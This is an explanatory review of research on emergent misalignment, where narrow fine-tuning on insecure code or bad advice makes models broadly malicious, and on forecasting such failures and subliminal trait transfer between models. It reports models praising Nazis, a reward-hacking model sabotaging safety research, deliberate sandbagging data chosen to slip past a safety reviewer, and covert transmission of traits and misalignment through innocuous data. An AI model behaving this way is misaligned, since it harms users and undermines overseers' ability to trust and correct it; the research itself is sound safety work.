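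Of the methods discussed here for predicting a trained model's behavior, this one has been tested on the behaviors most relevant to safety. The forecasts used only the smaller samples, although the team also had the larger ones and published both together. Like a scaling law for loss, the method extrapolates a measured trend, here to as many as a thousand times more queries. But it assumes that the later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. If attackers change their approach after seeing how the model responds, or users start giving it a new kind of work, the earlier worst cases may predict later ones poorly.

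## Why does narrow harmful training make models broadly misaligned, and who predicted it?

Predictions about a trained model may no longer hold after further training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure computer code. The model began praising Nazis and giving malicious advice in conversations unrelated to code, which the team called emergent misalignment. Researchers have proposed several explanations, most of them after the result was known.

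### The insecure-code experiment

The fine-tuning data consisted of 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the assistant didn't mention. The team then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that, in the original experiment, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to 48 questions the team had registered in advance. The 6% rate is probably the better guide to how common the effect was.

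Owain Evans, whose team did the work, describes the main controls in a mid-2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. The misalignment disappeared when the team removed the flaws from the code, and mostly disappeared when they kept the flaws but had the user ask for insecure code for a computer security class. So the effect depends on both the code and what the request implies about it. Weaker models were much less affected by this dataset, possibly because they couldn't tell what was wrong with the code.

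The effect isn't limited to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports it in GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects, and in a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. Researchers at Anthropic later found it in a more realistic setting, where a model learned to cheat on coding tasks. When they used that model to help with safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

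The loss of safety training can't fully explain why fine-tuning on bad advice makes models broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it already gave some misaligned answers, but only on a few topics. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the ordinary version did after the same fine-tuning.

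### Did anyone expect it?

Betley's team found the effect by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory or argument that had predicted it. In a pre-registered survey, the team asked experts what they expected without revealing the result, and the experts failed to predict it. Evans calls this "a little survey", so it is better evidence that the result surprised people than that nobody could have predicted it.

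The result surprised Evans too. In an online discussion, he agreed that nothing in the training loss would have stopped bad behavior from spreading to ordinary conversations. He would still have expected the model to remain helpful and harmless there, because fine-tuning through OpenAI's service usually preserves abilities outside the training topic.

A general expectation that training has strange side effects might have made the result less surprising, but it fits almost any outcome. A useful forecast would have been that training on insecure code makes a model malicious on other subjects, but mostly doesn't when the code is written for a class. Ideally, it would also have included how often the malice appears. In November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still described the cause as contested.

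### Features for bad characters

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million dictionary entries on activations from pre-training text, then measured how active each entry was on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 entries whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models, steered the model with each one, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

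A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect on misalignment. It responds to quotes from morally dubious characters and to prompts meant to get around a model's rules by giving it a role to play. Making the feature more active caused misalignment in the original GPT-4o, and making it less active reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm.

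They argue that pre-training teaches a model to represent many kinds of character, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice amplifies the bad characters, because this makes such outputs more likely and so lowers the loss. The representations of these characters also influence answers on other subjects, so the model misbehaves there too.

Reinforcement learning provides some support for this. A reward is a single number for each answer, so it contains much less information than an example of what to write. If such a weak signal can cause broad misalignment, the model probably already had a representation that could produce it. The reasoning models also sometimes wrote that they were adopting a "bad boy persona" before giving a bad answer.

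Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Such stories are a likely source of the features, but retraining without them would be a stronger test.

Losing a good character may contribute as much to broad misalignment as gaining a bad one. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that the feature whose activation fell most in misaligned models responds to clear, instructional writing. Strengthening this feature reduced the misalignment score to below 1% in every misaligned model tested.

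The toxic persona feature separated misaligned from aligned models perfectly, although this is less impressive than it sounds because Wang's team had selected features that rose in misaligned models. A better test used mixtures of correct and incorrect examples. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was therefore a useful early warning, but only after fine-tuning. (Researchers have also used related directions, called persona vectors, to screen training data.)

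### Fine-tuning as evidence about a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a broader theory that doesn't depend on any particular feature. To predict text well, a model has to predict what many real people and fictional characters would write. On this view, later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes when a user talks to it. Marks and colleagues expect each training example to make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that request.

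One can express the idea with Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{helpful}\mid\text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})}\times\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{malicious})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{helpful})}$$

In a hypothetical example, the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious character is twice as likely as a helpful one to write each piece of insecure code. Ten pieces multiply the odds by 1,024, which makes the two characters about equally likely. If the user asked for insecure code for a class, a helpful character would be about as likely to write it as a malicious one, so the odds would barely change. This is consistent with the control experiment in Betley et al., where models trained on such requests did not become broadly misaligned.

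The formula doesn't explain why the malice spreads to other subjects. An assistant that sabotages Python code but is otherwise kind would fit the training data just as well as a thoroughly malicious one, so which one the model becomes has to depend on how probable each was beforehand. Evans argues that the narrow character would be very strange and would hardly ever appear in pre-training text, while broadly malicious people and villains are common there.

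The formula, taken literally, also predicts far too large an effect. In the invented example, training on 6,000 pieces of insecure code would completely remove the helpful character. The real models gave misaligned answers only some of the time, and Evans describes this as a mixture of the old helpful persona and various bad ones.

Some results fit the theory less easily. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used training data that included answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment than the highest-rated ones, as the theory suggests, but the highest-rated answers caused some too. Good chemistry answers are not evidence of a malicious character, so fine-tuning must also have damaged the model's alignment in some other way.

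### Why the broad change may be easier to learn

In 2026, Anna Soligo and colleagues proposed another explanation, based on optimization. They compared broad misalignment with a narrow version, in which a model gives bad advice on one subject and behaves normally on others. They showed that a model can learn the narrow version if training penalizes changes to its answers on other subjects. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning produces the broad version because it is more efficient, reaching a lower loss for a change of a given size, and more stable, meaning that the loss rises less when the solution is disturbed.

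Efficiency matters because gradient descent moves the weights in each direction in proportion to the slope of the loss. As a simplified example, suppose the loss initially falls by 2 per unit of movement in the broad direction and by 1 per unit in a perpendicular, narrow direction. A small step of size $\eta$ then moves the weights by $2\eta$ in the broad direction and $\eta$ in the narrow one. The loss falls by $4\eta$ and $\eta$ respectively, so 80% of the improvement comes from the broad change, even if the data doesn't directly favor broad misalignment.

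The optimization account is compatible with the character theory. It explains why training would lead to the broad solution once both broad and narrow solutions are available. The character theory suggests why the broad solution is easier to reach. If pre-training has already built a representation of malicious characters, strengthening it may take a smaller change than building a special rule for Python code.

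Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk given soon after the discovery, adds that nothing in the insecure-code data rewards the model for staying aligned elsewhere. In a later experiment, the same team included data that did, by mixing ordinary recipes with seafood recipes that contained a harmful ingredient, as the interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, explains in a summary of the conversation. When asked how to make money quickly, the fine-tuned model gave normal advice, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. The ordinary recipes had limited the misalignment to topics related to the sea, but it still extended well beyond cooking.

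Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary training could reach a less harmful solution by chance. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice many times with different learning-rate schedules, and looked for pairs of runs in which the one with lower training loss was also better aligned. On 320 test questions, the largest alignment advantage in such a pair was about 2 points out of 100. Lower training loss usually went with more misalignment. This fits Soligo's account, although the test covered only one dataset and one way of varying the training.

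Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, made a related proposal with a testable prediction. Betley's team had fine-tuned its open models with LoRA, which changes a weight matrix only by adding the product of two thin matrices. The width of the thin matrices, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and columns, full fine-tuning can adjust 25 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 50 adjusts 500,000. Cundy suggested that this limit forces a model to strengthen an existing bad persona instead of learning a specific skill. If so, misalignment should peak at a middle rank, because a model can't learn much at a very low rank and can learn the narrow task at a very high one.

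In tests of ranks from 2 to 512, misalignment did peak at around 50. But the rate was only about 2%, most of the effect came from two questions, and misalignment remained at the highest ranks. Li, Dai and colleagues later found emergent misalignment in 12 models after fine-tuning all of each model's weights. So misalignment doesn't require a limit on rank, though the limit may affect how much appears.

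Gouki Minegishi and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation based on superposition, in which feature directions overlap. Strengthening one feature partly strengthens those that overlap with it, so training on bad advice could also strengthen harmful features. According to Zhang and colleagues, Minegishi's team found that the training data and a harmful direction share a geometric space that pushes the model's output toward harm. Someone who measured the overlaps before training could in principle predict which features would strengthen, but not how much the model's behavior would change.

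### Testing the accounts on one model

Nadaf compared two families of explanation. In the first, bad training data is evidence about its author, and the model already has a general representation of different kinds of author. In the second, broad misalignment is a by-product of weight changes that happen to help with the narrow task. The two families differ in what a researcher should find in the model before fine-tuning.

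To look for an existing representation, Nadaf had an open 14-billion-parameter model read the same responses under two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker was described. Nadaf extracted four directions for each of four subjects, and these overlapped far more across subjects than random directions would.

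Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Since Nadaf had chosen the directions before fine-tuning, this is some of the best evidence that broad misalignment uses structure already in the original model.

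But the fine-tuned model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on. Removing the directions may have left it unable to represent any bad character, and so unable to learn even the narrow behavior. Removing them after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

Other predictions had mixed results. One version of the first account implies that the model's weights can move toward the bad persona with almost no effect on the pre-training loss. Nadaf found instead that the loss curved more steeply in that direction than in random directions. If bad data is evidence about its author, spreading the same amount of it over four subjects should cause more misalignment than using one subject. Nadaf found a small effect of this kind in the probabilities of prepared answers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in the answers the model gave.

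Nadaf also tried to forecast misalignment from the first step of fine-tuning. For each test question, Nadaf calculated how much that step would favor a misaligned answer over an aligned one. This correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes measured during training, up to 375 steps later. However, most of the correlation came from some questions being easier to shift than others, whatever the training data. In this model, insecure code written for a class produced slightly more misaligned answers than ordinary insecure code, but the forecast didn't identify it as the more harmful dataset.

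### Is there a single misalignment direction?

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues proposed that different kinds of narrow training lead to the same internal change. They averaged a model's activations over misaligned answers, did the same for aligned answers, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the resulting direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from other misaligned models made them less misaligned. Directions from different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

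Li and colleagues argue that this agreement depends on how similar the datasets are. In their experiments with Olmo, an open model, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In a Qwen model, the directions from bad medical advice and from the same advice rewritten as code had a similarity of 0.46.

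The effect of removing a direction also depended on which model it came from. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. So removing a direction can reduce misalignment in one model and increase it in another.

This is strong evidence against a universal direction, but not against shared features. An average difference includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of answers, possibly even their format. Wang's toxic persona feature became more active after training on either code or advice. Nadaf found a similarity of 0.90 between the internal changes in three fine-tuned models, but all three were trained on bad advice in much the same format, so that result fits Li's findings too.

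### Does distance from the training data predict misalignment?

Li and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment is an ordinary case of generalization, in which prompts similar to the training data are affected most. They tested this in 12 combinations of model and dataset, using 822 user prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer. For each prompt, they took the original model's activations $h$ at the last token and compared them with $\mu$, the average for the training prompts:

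$$\text{distance} = 1-\cos(h,\mu)$$

Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how harmful or malicious it was. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to receive worse answers, with an average correlation of −0.73, compared with only −0.07 in the original models.

The −0.73 doesn't describe individual prompts, because the team sorted them by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20, and correlated the group averages. Averaging removes much of the variation that distance doesn't explain. If the relationship is linear, the other variation is independent, and distance is nearly constant within each group, a correlation of $r$ between individual prompts becomes

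$$R = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+(1-r^2)/20}}$$

The team's average ordinary linear correlation was −0.72. Under these assumptions, the correlation for individual prompts would be about −0.22, and distance would explain only about 5% of the variation in their scores. Some of the remaining variation is scoring noise, which is reasonable to average out, but the method is much better at ranking groups of prompts than individual ones.

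The team also reported the layer with the best correlation for each model. The relationship was negative in many other layers, so choosing the best layer didn't create the correlation, but it probably made it look stronger. The relationship reversed in one model when the team used another measure of distance. Open-ended prompts, which leave more room for a harmful answer, also tended to be closer to the medical, financial and sports advice. This could account for part of the correlation in 8 of the 12 settings, but not in the four with insecure code.

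The distances come from the model before fine-tuning, but the team already knew the later scores when it chose the layers, so the result is a retrodiction. To make a forecast, the team would need to fix the layer and the distance measure first, then apply them to a new dataset. A more basic limitation is that the main measure uses only the prompts, so it would give the same distance for insecure and secure code written in response to the same requests, even though only the insecure code causes misalignment.

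Zhang and colleagues used the original model's activations to predict the fine-tuned model's average score on individual questions, with at least 50 answers per question. Their predictions explained 20–50% of the variation between questions. The original activations therefore contain useful information, but with this method the researchers could use it only after fitting the predictor to scores from the fine-tuned model.

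Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models they had instructed to be evil. The instructed models showed no consistent relationship with distance. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning switches on an evil character everywhere. It is less of a problem for Evans's mixture of personas, because a prompt that resembles the training data could make a bad persona more likely.

### What each account would have predicted

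Knowing about features for bad characters would have helped very little in predicting the results of the insecure-code experiment from its plan alone. Templeton and colleagues had already found steerable features for deception and power-seeking in 2024, but nothing indicated that training on insecure code would strengthen them. Wang's team found the toxic persona feature by starting with misaligned models and questions that revealed their misalignment. The feature became useful for prediction only later, when the team could track it in models trained on new mixtures of data.

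The optimization account would have predicted broad misalignment if the broad solution was more efficient than the narrow one, but Soligo and colleagues had to train both kinds of model to find out which was more efficient. Varma's theory of grokking has a similar limitation, because it predicts that a critical dataset size exists but not what it is. Distance from the training data would have suggested which questions to worry about, but not that the code needed to be insecure.

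The character theory would have predicted this best. It explains why training on code with hidden flaws might lead to malice elsewhere, and why explicitly requesting the flaws should prevent this. In this report's terms, it is an informal mechanistic theory, since it derives behavior from pre-training text and the fine-tuning examples. Marks and colleagues credit the main idea to work published from 2022 onward, so it was already available. But insecure code could equally suggest a careless or incompetent programmer, and the theory doesn't predict which character the model will adopt or how often that character will appear.

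Since the discovery, the theory has helped researchers find new effects. Evans's team wanted to know whether a model could become misaligned without any bad behavior in its training data. Thinking in terms of characters, they fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's life and tastes, such as his favorite composer, that together identified him. The model then gave its name as Hitler and expressed his political views, although the team had kept politics out of the training data. They got similar results with US presidents, including some of the earliest.

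## Can misalignment be forecast before a model is trained?

All the explanations of the insecure-code result came after the result was known. A developer deciding whether to fine-tune a model has only the model before fine-tuning and the new dataset. The developer could forecast the result from patterns in how earlier models responded to earlier datasets, or derive the new data's effect from the mathematics of training.

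### A benchmark for forecasts

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, wrote more than 5,000 questions for developers' forecasts, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. Each asks whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would clearly increase the rate of one failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

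Ten of the datasets each demonstrate one failure in one subject. In one, a coding assistant deliberately does worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. The team kept only examples that a language model acting as a safety reviewer did not flag. Six other datasets contain accurate answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The remaining sixteen come from two public collections of fine-tuning data, and most of the sixteen have bad examples mixed in.

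To find out which failures emerged, the team tested the models before and after fine-tuning with 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode, sampling 20 responses to each question. One option in each question showed the failure. The team counted a failure as having emerged only if the model chose that option significantly more often after fine-tuning and the increase was larger than harmless data usually caused in the same model. The second condition matters because fine-tuning can change a model's preferences even when the training data favors none of them. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found this drift, and found that initially stronger preferences drift more.

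The test used 426 questions about the five most capable models in the benchmark and nine datasets. The forecaster had not been fitted to any of these models or datasets. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 cases, or about 22%.

### Four signals

The forecaster combines four numbers. The base rate $\alpha$ is how often the failure mode emerged in the earlier fine-tuning runs. The coherence score $\gamma$ is a language model's rating of how consistently the dataset teaches the failure in question. Before the rating, another model samples 100 to 200 of the dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. The spillover score $B$ is the dataset's highest coherence score for any failure mode. The susceptibility $b$ is how often the target model chooses the bad option before fine-tuning.

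The spillover score draws on the idea that training a model on narrow bad data can bring out a generally bad character. In the benchmark, the score had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failure modes a dataset caused.

A logistic regression turns the four numbers into a probability. After rescaling each signal to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training cases, Chen and colleagues fitted

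$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},\qquad s = -1.97 + 0.96\,\alpha - 0.50\,\gamma + 2.40\,B - 0.19\,b$$

If every signal is average, $s = -1.97$ and the forecast is 12%. If $\gamma$ and $B$ are both one standard deviation above average, the forecast rises to 48%. If $\alpha$ is also one standard deviation above average, the forecast rises to 71%.

The negative weight on $\gamma$ doesn't mean that teaching a failure consistently makes it less likely. $B$ is the largest of the $\gamma$ scores, so the two are almost interchangeable (their correlation is 0.97), and the regression can overweight one and offset the error with the other. Leaving $\gamma$ out barely changes the forecasts.

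### How good the forecasts were

The forecaster's AUROC was 0.801, so it ranked a case where the failure emerged above one where it didn't about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Frontier models that read only the question and a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. An open model fine-tuned on the forecasting task scored 0.682. Models forecasting their own behavior scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. Three frontier models improved to between 0.72 and 0.76 when they could see how weaker models had behaved after training on the same dataset, but that information exists only if someone has already trained the weaker models on it.

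AUROC measures only the ranking of the cases. The Brier score also measures whether the probabilities are right. It is the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the failure emerged and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The forecaster scored 0.134. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, but a better baseline is to answer 22% every time, which would score

$$0.22\times0.78\approx0.17$$

The forecaster's error is therefore a little under a quarter smaller than that of a constant forecast that always predicts the overall failure rate. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, ranked the cases almost as well (0.785) when the team gave it the same four signals, but its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than the constant forecast's.

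The base rate alone has an AUROC of 0.713, higher than that of any directly prompted frontier model. But it can't help a developer choose between two datasets, because it is the same for both. Among cases about the same failure mode, it scores exactly 0.5. The base rate and the susceptibility together score 0.70 in this comparison. Adding the two scores from reading the data raises this to 0.79, so the content of the dataset helps predict the outcome.

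The forecaster is much less informative about the model than about the dataset. Only $b$ depends on the target model, and its effect is small. Chen and colleagues describe their system as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is. They found that up to 40% of the variation in outcomes came from how particular models responded to particular datasets, though some of this was noise. This gap is serious because models differ in susceptibility. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible.

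The test was retrospective, but the team chose and fitted the forecaster without using the test cases, so the test was much closer to a real forecast than to an explanation of a known result. The forecasts don't extrapolate very far, though. The test models were weaker than the frontier models that served as forecasters, and the team made many of the test datasets in the same way as the training datasets. All the fine-tuning was supervised, meaning the models learned to imitate example answers, and each dataset had only 1,000 examples.

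### From multiple-choice answers to behavior

A model that selects a deceptive answer from a list won't necessarily deceive anyone in conversation. Some changes counted as failures were also small. In 15% of the positive cases involving non-benign data, the rate at which the model chose the bad option rose by less than one percentage point.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether their signals could help a developer clean a dataset. They removed 244 suspicious examples from a set of 1,000 ordinary conversations in UltraChat, a public collection, and fine-tuned several models on the rest. On the multiple-choice questions, the models were less misaligned than when trained on all the data, but most of the differences were tiny. For GPT-4.1, removing 244 examples at random worked better than removing the suspicious ones.

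The team then had another model hold conversations of up to 30 turns with versions of GPT-4.1, and a judge rated from 1 to 10 how concerning GPT-4.1's behavior was. GPT-4.1 scored 2.82 without further training, 2.95 after training on all the data, and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The last two scores are statistically indistinguishable, so filtering had no clear benefit. There was probably little misalignment to remove. When the team replaced 10% of the data with sycophantic business advice, filtering reduced misalignment on the multiple-choice test by 26% in one model and 59% in another.

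### Persona vectors

A forecaster with access to the target model's activations can measure how that model represents the training data. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this and other purposes. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the three main traits were evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

The method starts from a description of the trait in ordinary language, which a language model turns into pairs of opposite instructions. *Steering at the Source* (2026) gives examples for evil, in which one instruction tells the model to show malice and focus on harming people, and its counterpart tells it to be ethical and helpful. The model answers questions under both kinds of instruction. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains, the persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups:

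$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{opposite}}$$

To screen a dataset, Runjin Chen's team compared each training answer $y_i$ with the answer $\hat y_i$ that the untrained model would give to the same prompt $x_i$:

$$\Delta = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(x_i,y_i)-h(x_i,\hat y_i)\big)\cdot\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The dot product measures how far the activations lie along the trait's direction. Subtracting the model's own answer matters because training changes the model little if it already answers as the dataset does. The team found that datasets with a larger $\Delta$ tended to produce a larger increase in the trait after fine-tuning.

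This might work partly because fine-tuning can have nearly the same effect as adding a constant vector to the activations, as *Where is the Mind?* points out. If that vector points along $v$, fine-tuning is equivalent to steering the model toward the trait. $\Delta$ also depends on the answers, unlike distance from the training prompts. To convert $\Delta$ into a probability, a developer would need to know how the trait changed after earlier fine-tuning runs.

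### Simulating training without training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to forecast changes without choosing a direction for each trait. They averaged the untrained model's activations at the end of each training example. Then, while the same model answered test questions, they added a multiple of this average to its activations at every layer:

$$\tilde a = a + c\,\bar h_{\text{data}}$$

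In one experiment, the training data encouraged a preference for an animal, a politician or a place without any visible reference to it. The table gives the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each target.

| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
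| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom are good. The forecast for Reagan has the right direction but misses most of the change, and the one for New York has the wrong direction. The team tried values of $c$ from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a forecaster would have to choose one in advance. The choice matters because values of 3 or more can make the model produce nonsense. Forecasting took at most roughly a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning, so the method might be useful as a quick warning if someone fixed $c$ beforehand.

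### A theorem about hidden traits

Data like these come from research on subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. They told a language model, the teacher, to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any output that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers, and it also came to prefer owls. Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

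A forecaster who reads the numbers will find nothing wrong with them, but Cloud's team proved a theorem that predicts the effect without using the content of the data. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, that the teacher takes one small gradient step that reduces some loss $L$, and that the student then takes a small step to imitate the teacher's outputs on any inputs. Then the student's step can't point away from the teacher's, and will generally reduce $L$ too.

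Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate the core of the proof. Let $\Delta\theta$ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let the matrix $J$ contain the slopes of the imitated outputs with respect to each weight. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta\theta$. One gradient step on the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the student's weights by

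$$\delta = \eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta\theta$$

The dot product of the two changes is

$$\Delta\theta\cdot\delta = \eta\,\|J\Delta\theta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The teacher moved downhill on its own loss, so $\Delta\theta = -\eta_T\nabla L$, where $\eta_T$ is its learning rate. The student's step therefore changes that loss by about

$$\nabla L\cdot\delta = -\frac{\eta}{\eta_T}\,\|J\Delta\theta\|^2$$

This is negative unless the teacher's training left the imitated outputs unchanged.

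An invented network with two weights shows how this works. Its visible output is $w_1+w_2$, its hidden trait is $w_1$, and both weights start at zero in the teacher and the student. Training the teacher on the trait raises its $w_1$ to 0.1, so its visible output is also 0.1. The student is trained only on that output. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step raises both of its weights to 0.05. Its visible output is then 0.1, the same as the teacher's, and its hidden trait is 0.05, half the teacher's.

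Suppose another student's visible output is $w_2-w_1$. Imitating the same value of 0.1 raises its $w_2$ to 0.05 but lowers its $w_1$ to −0.05, so the trait moves the wrong way. In a real network, the current weights determine how a small change in any one of them affects each output, so two networks with different starting weights can respond differently to the same data, and the proof no longer applies.

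### Beyond the first step

The proof covers only one training step, but real students take thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens after the first step, using one of Cloud's experiments on small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned to classify digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. Across 100 runs, students classified digits with an average accuracy of 55%, although they had never seen a digit in training.

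At each training step, the team compared the update direction that would help the student imitate the spare outputs with the one that would help it classify digits. The two agreed slightly on 78% of steps, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When the team removed the shared part from every step, the student still learned to match the spare outputs, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%, the same as guessing. So a very weak agreement, repeated over many steps, caused the transfer.

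*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar derivation to explain why students in this setup learn more from random noise than from real images, and why they learn more with more spare outputs. When there are few spare outputs, less of the teacher's change is visible in them. Experiments agreed with the theory, but researchers already knew the main patterns, so its explanations are largely retrodictions.

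The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a habit will transfer, even when teacher and student start from the same weights. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, then trained the student only on the teacher's outputs for digits. In convolutional networks, a common design for images, essentially none of the confusion transferred. This is consistent with the theorem, because the confusion may barely affect the outputs that the student imitates.

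### Does the student need the same starting point?

Cloud's team found that traits transferred through numbers mostly when teacher and student came from the same base model, as the theorem suggests. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same for an ability. A teacher that had learned to count letters wrote answers to ordinary instructions, and students were trained on those answers. A student from the same base model improved at counting letters by 17 percentage points in one setup and 33 in another. A student from a different base model scored 9.5%, no better than before, though it could reach 81% with direct training on the task.

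Other experiments show that the teacher and student don't strictly need to start from the same model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model prompted to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on these sequences named cats in 57–80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran the most systematic test in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small Pythia models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. Each student learned from a teacher with a favorite animal, and the team counted how many students preferred that animal more than every comparable student of an unbiased teacher did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students exceeded that baseline, typically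 by 35 percentage points. When both starting weights and data order differed, 19% exceeded it, typically by less than one point. That is still far more than chance would produce, and a few students changed by much more than one point.

These results don't contradict the theorem, which gives a shared start as a sufficient condition for some transfer, not a necessary one. But a developer can't assume that using a different student model is safe. Part of the explanation may be that some signals are simple enough for any model to learn. When Tang and colleagues replaced the Pythia teachers' sequences with random numbers that had the same overall frequencies, 40–92% of the transfer between identical models remained. Cloud's team, working with larger models, had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

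Whether the student and teacher must start from the same model also depends on the kind of data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that a teacher can make other models sycophantic or misaligned by choosing which examples they train on from an existing set of preferred and rejected answers. Tang and colleagues found that when students learn directly from a teacher's next-token probabilities, those that share the teacher's base model have no consistent advantage. However, those probabilities include the probability of the animal's own name, and removing animal names from a related version of the training greatly reduced the transfer.

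### Forecasting which traits will transfer

The theorem gives the same guarantee for every trait, but students acquire some preferences easily and others not at all. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found a way to predict which preferences transfer. They measured how an instruction to love a certain animal changed the model's average activations, then steered the untrained model by adding that change without the instruction. Across 16 animals, the more often the steered model named an animal, the more often a Qwen student tended to name it after training (rank correlation 0.75). Steering failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and none of those preferences transferred.

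This comes close to a practical forecast because a developer could do the steering before training any student, but the developer would need to know what instruction the teacher received. Tang and colleagues found that, in Pythia models, steering no longer predicted transfer once they accounted for the strength of the teacher's own preference, which is easier to measure.

This work also connects the theorem to Cloud's owl experiment, although the theorem doesn't strictly cover that case. The theorem assumes that training changed the teacher's weights, but the owl teacher was given an instruction, which changes only its activations. If the instruction acts like adding a constant vector to those activations, a change in weights could have nearly the same effect.

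The details of training matter in ways that the theorem doesn't predict. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer was strongest when LoRA fine-tuning used a middle rank and disappeared when all the weights were trained. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt from its training, but in 13% without it.

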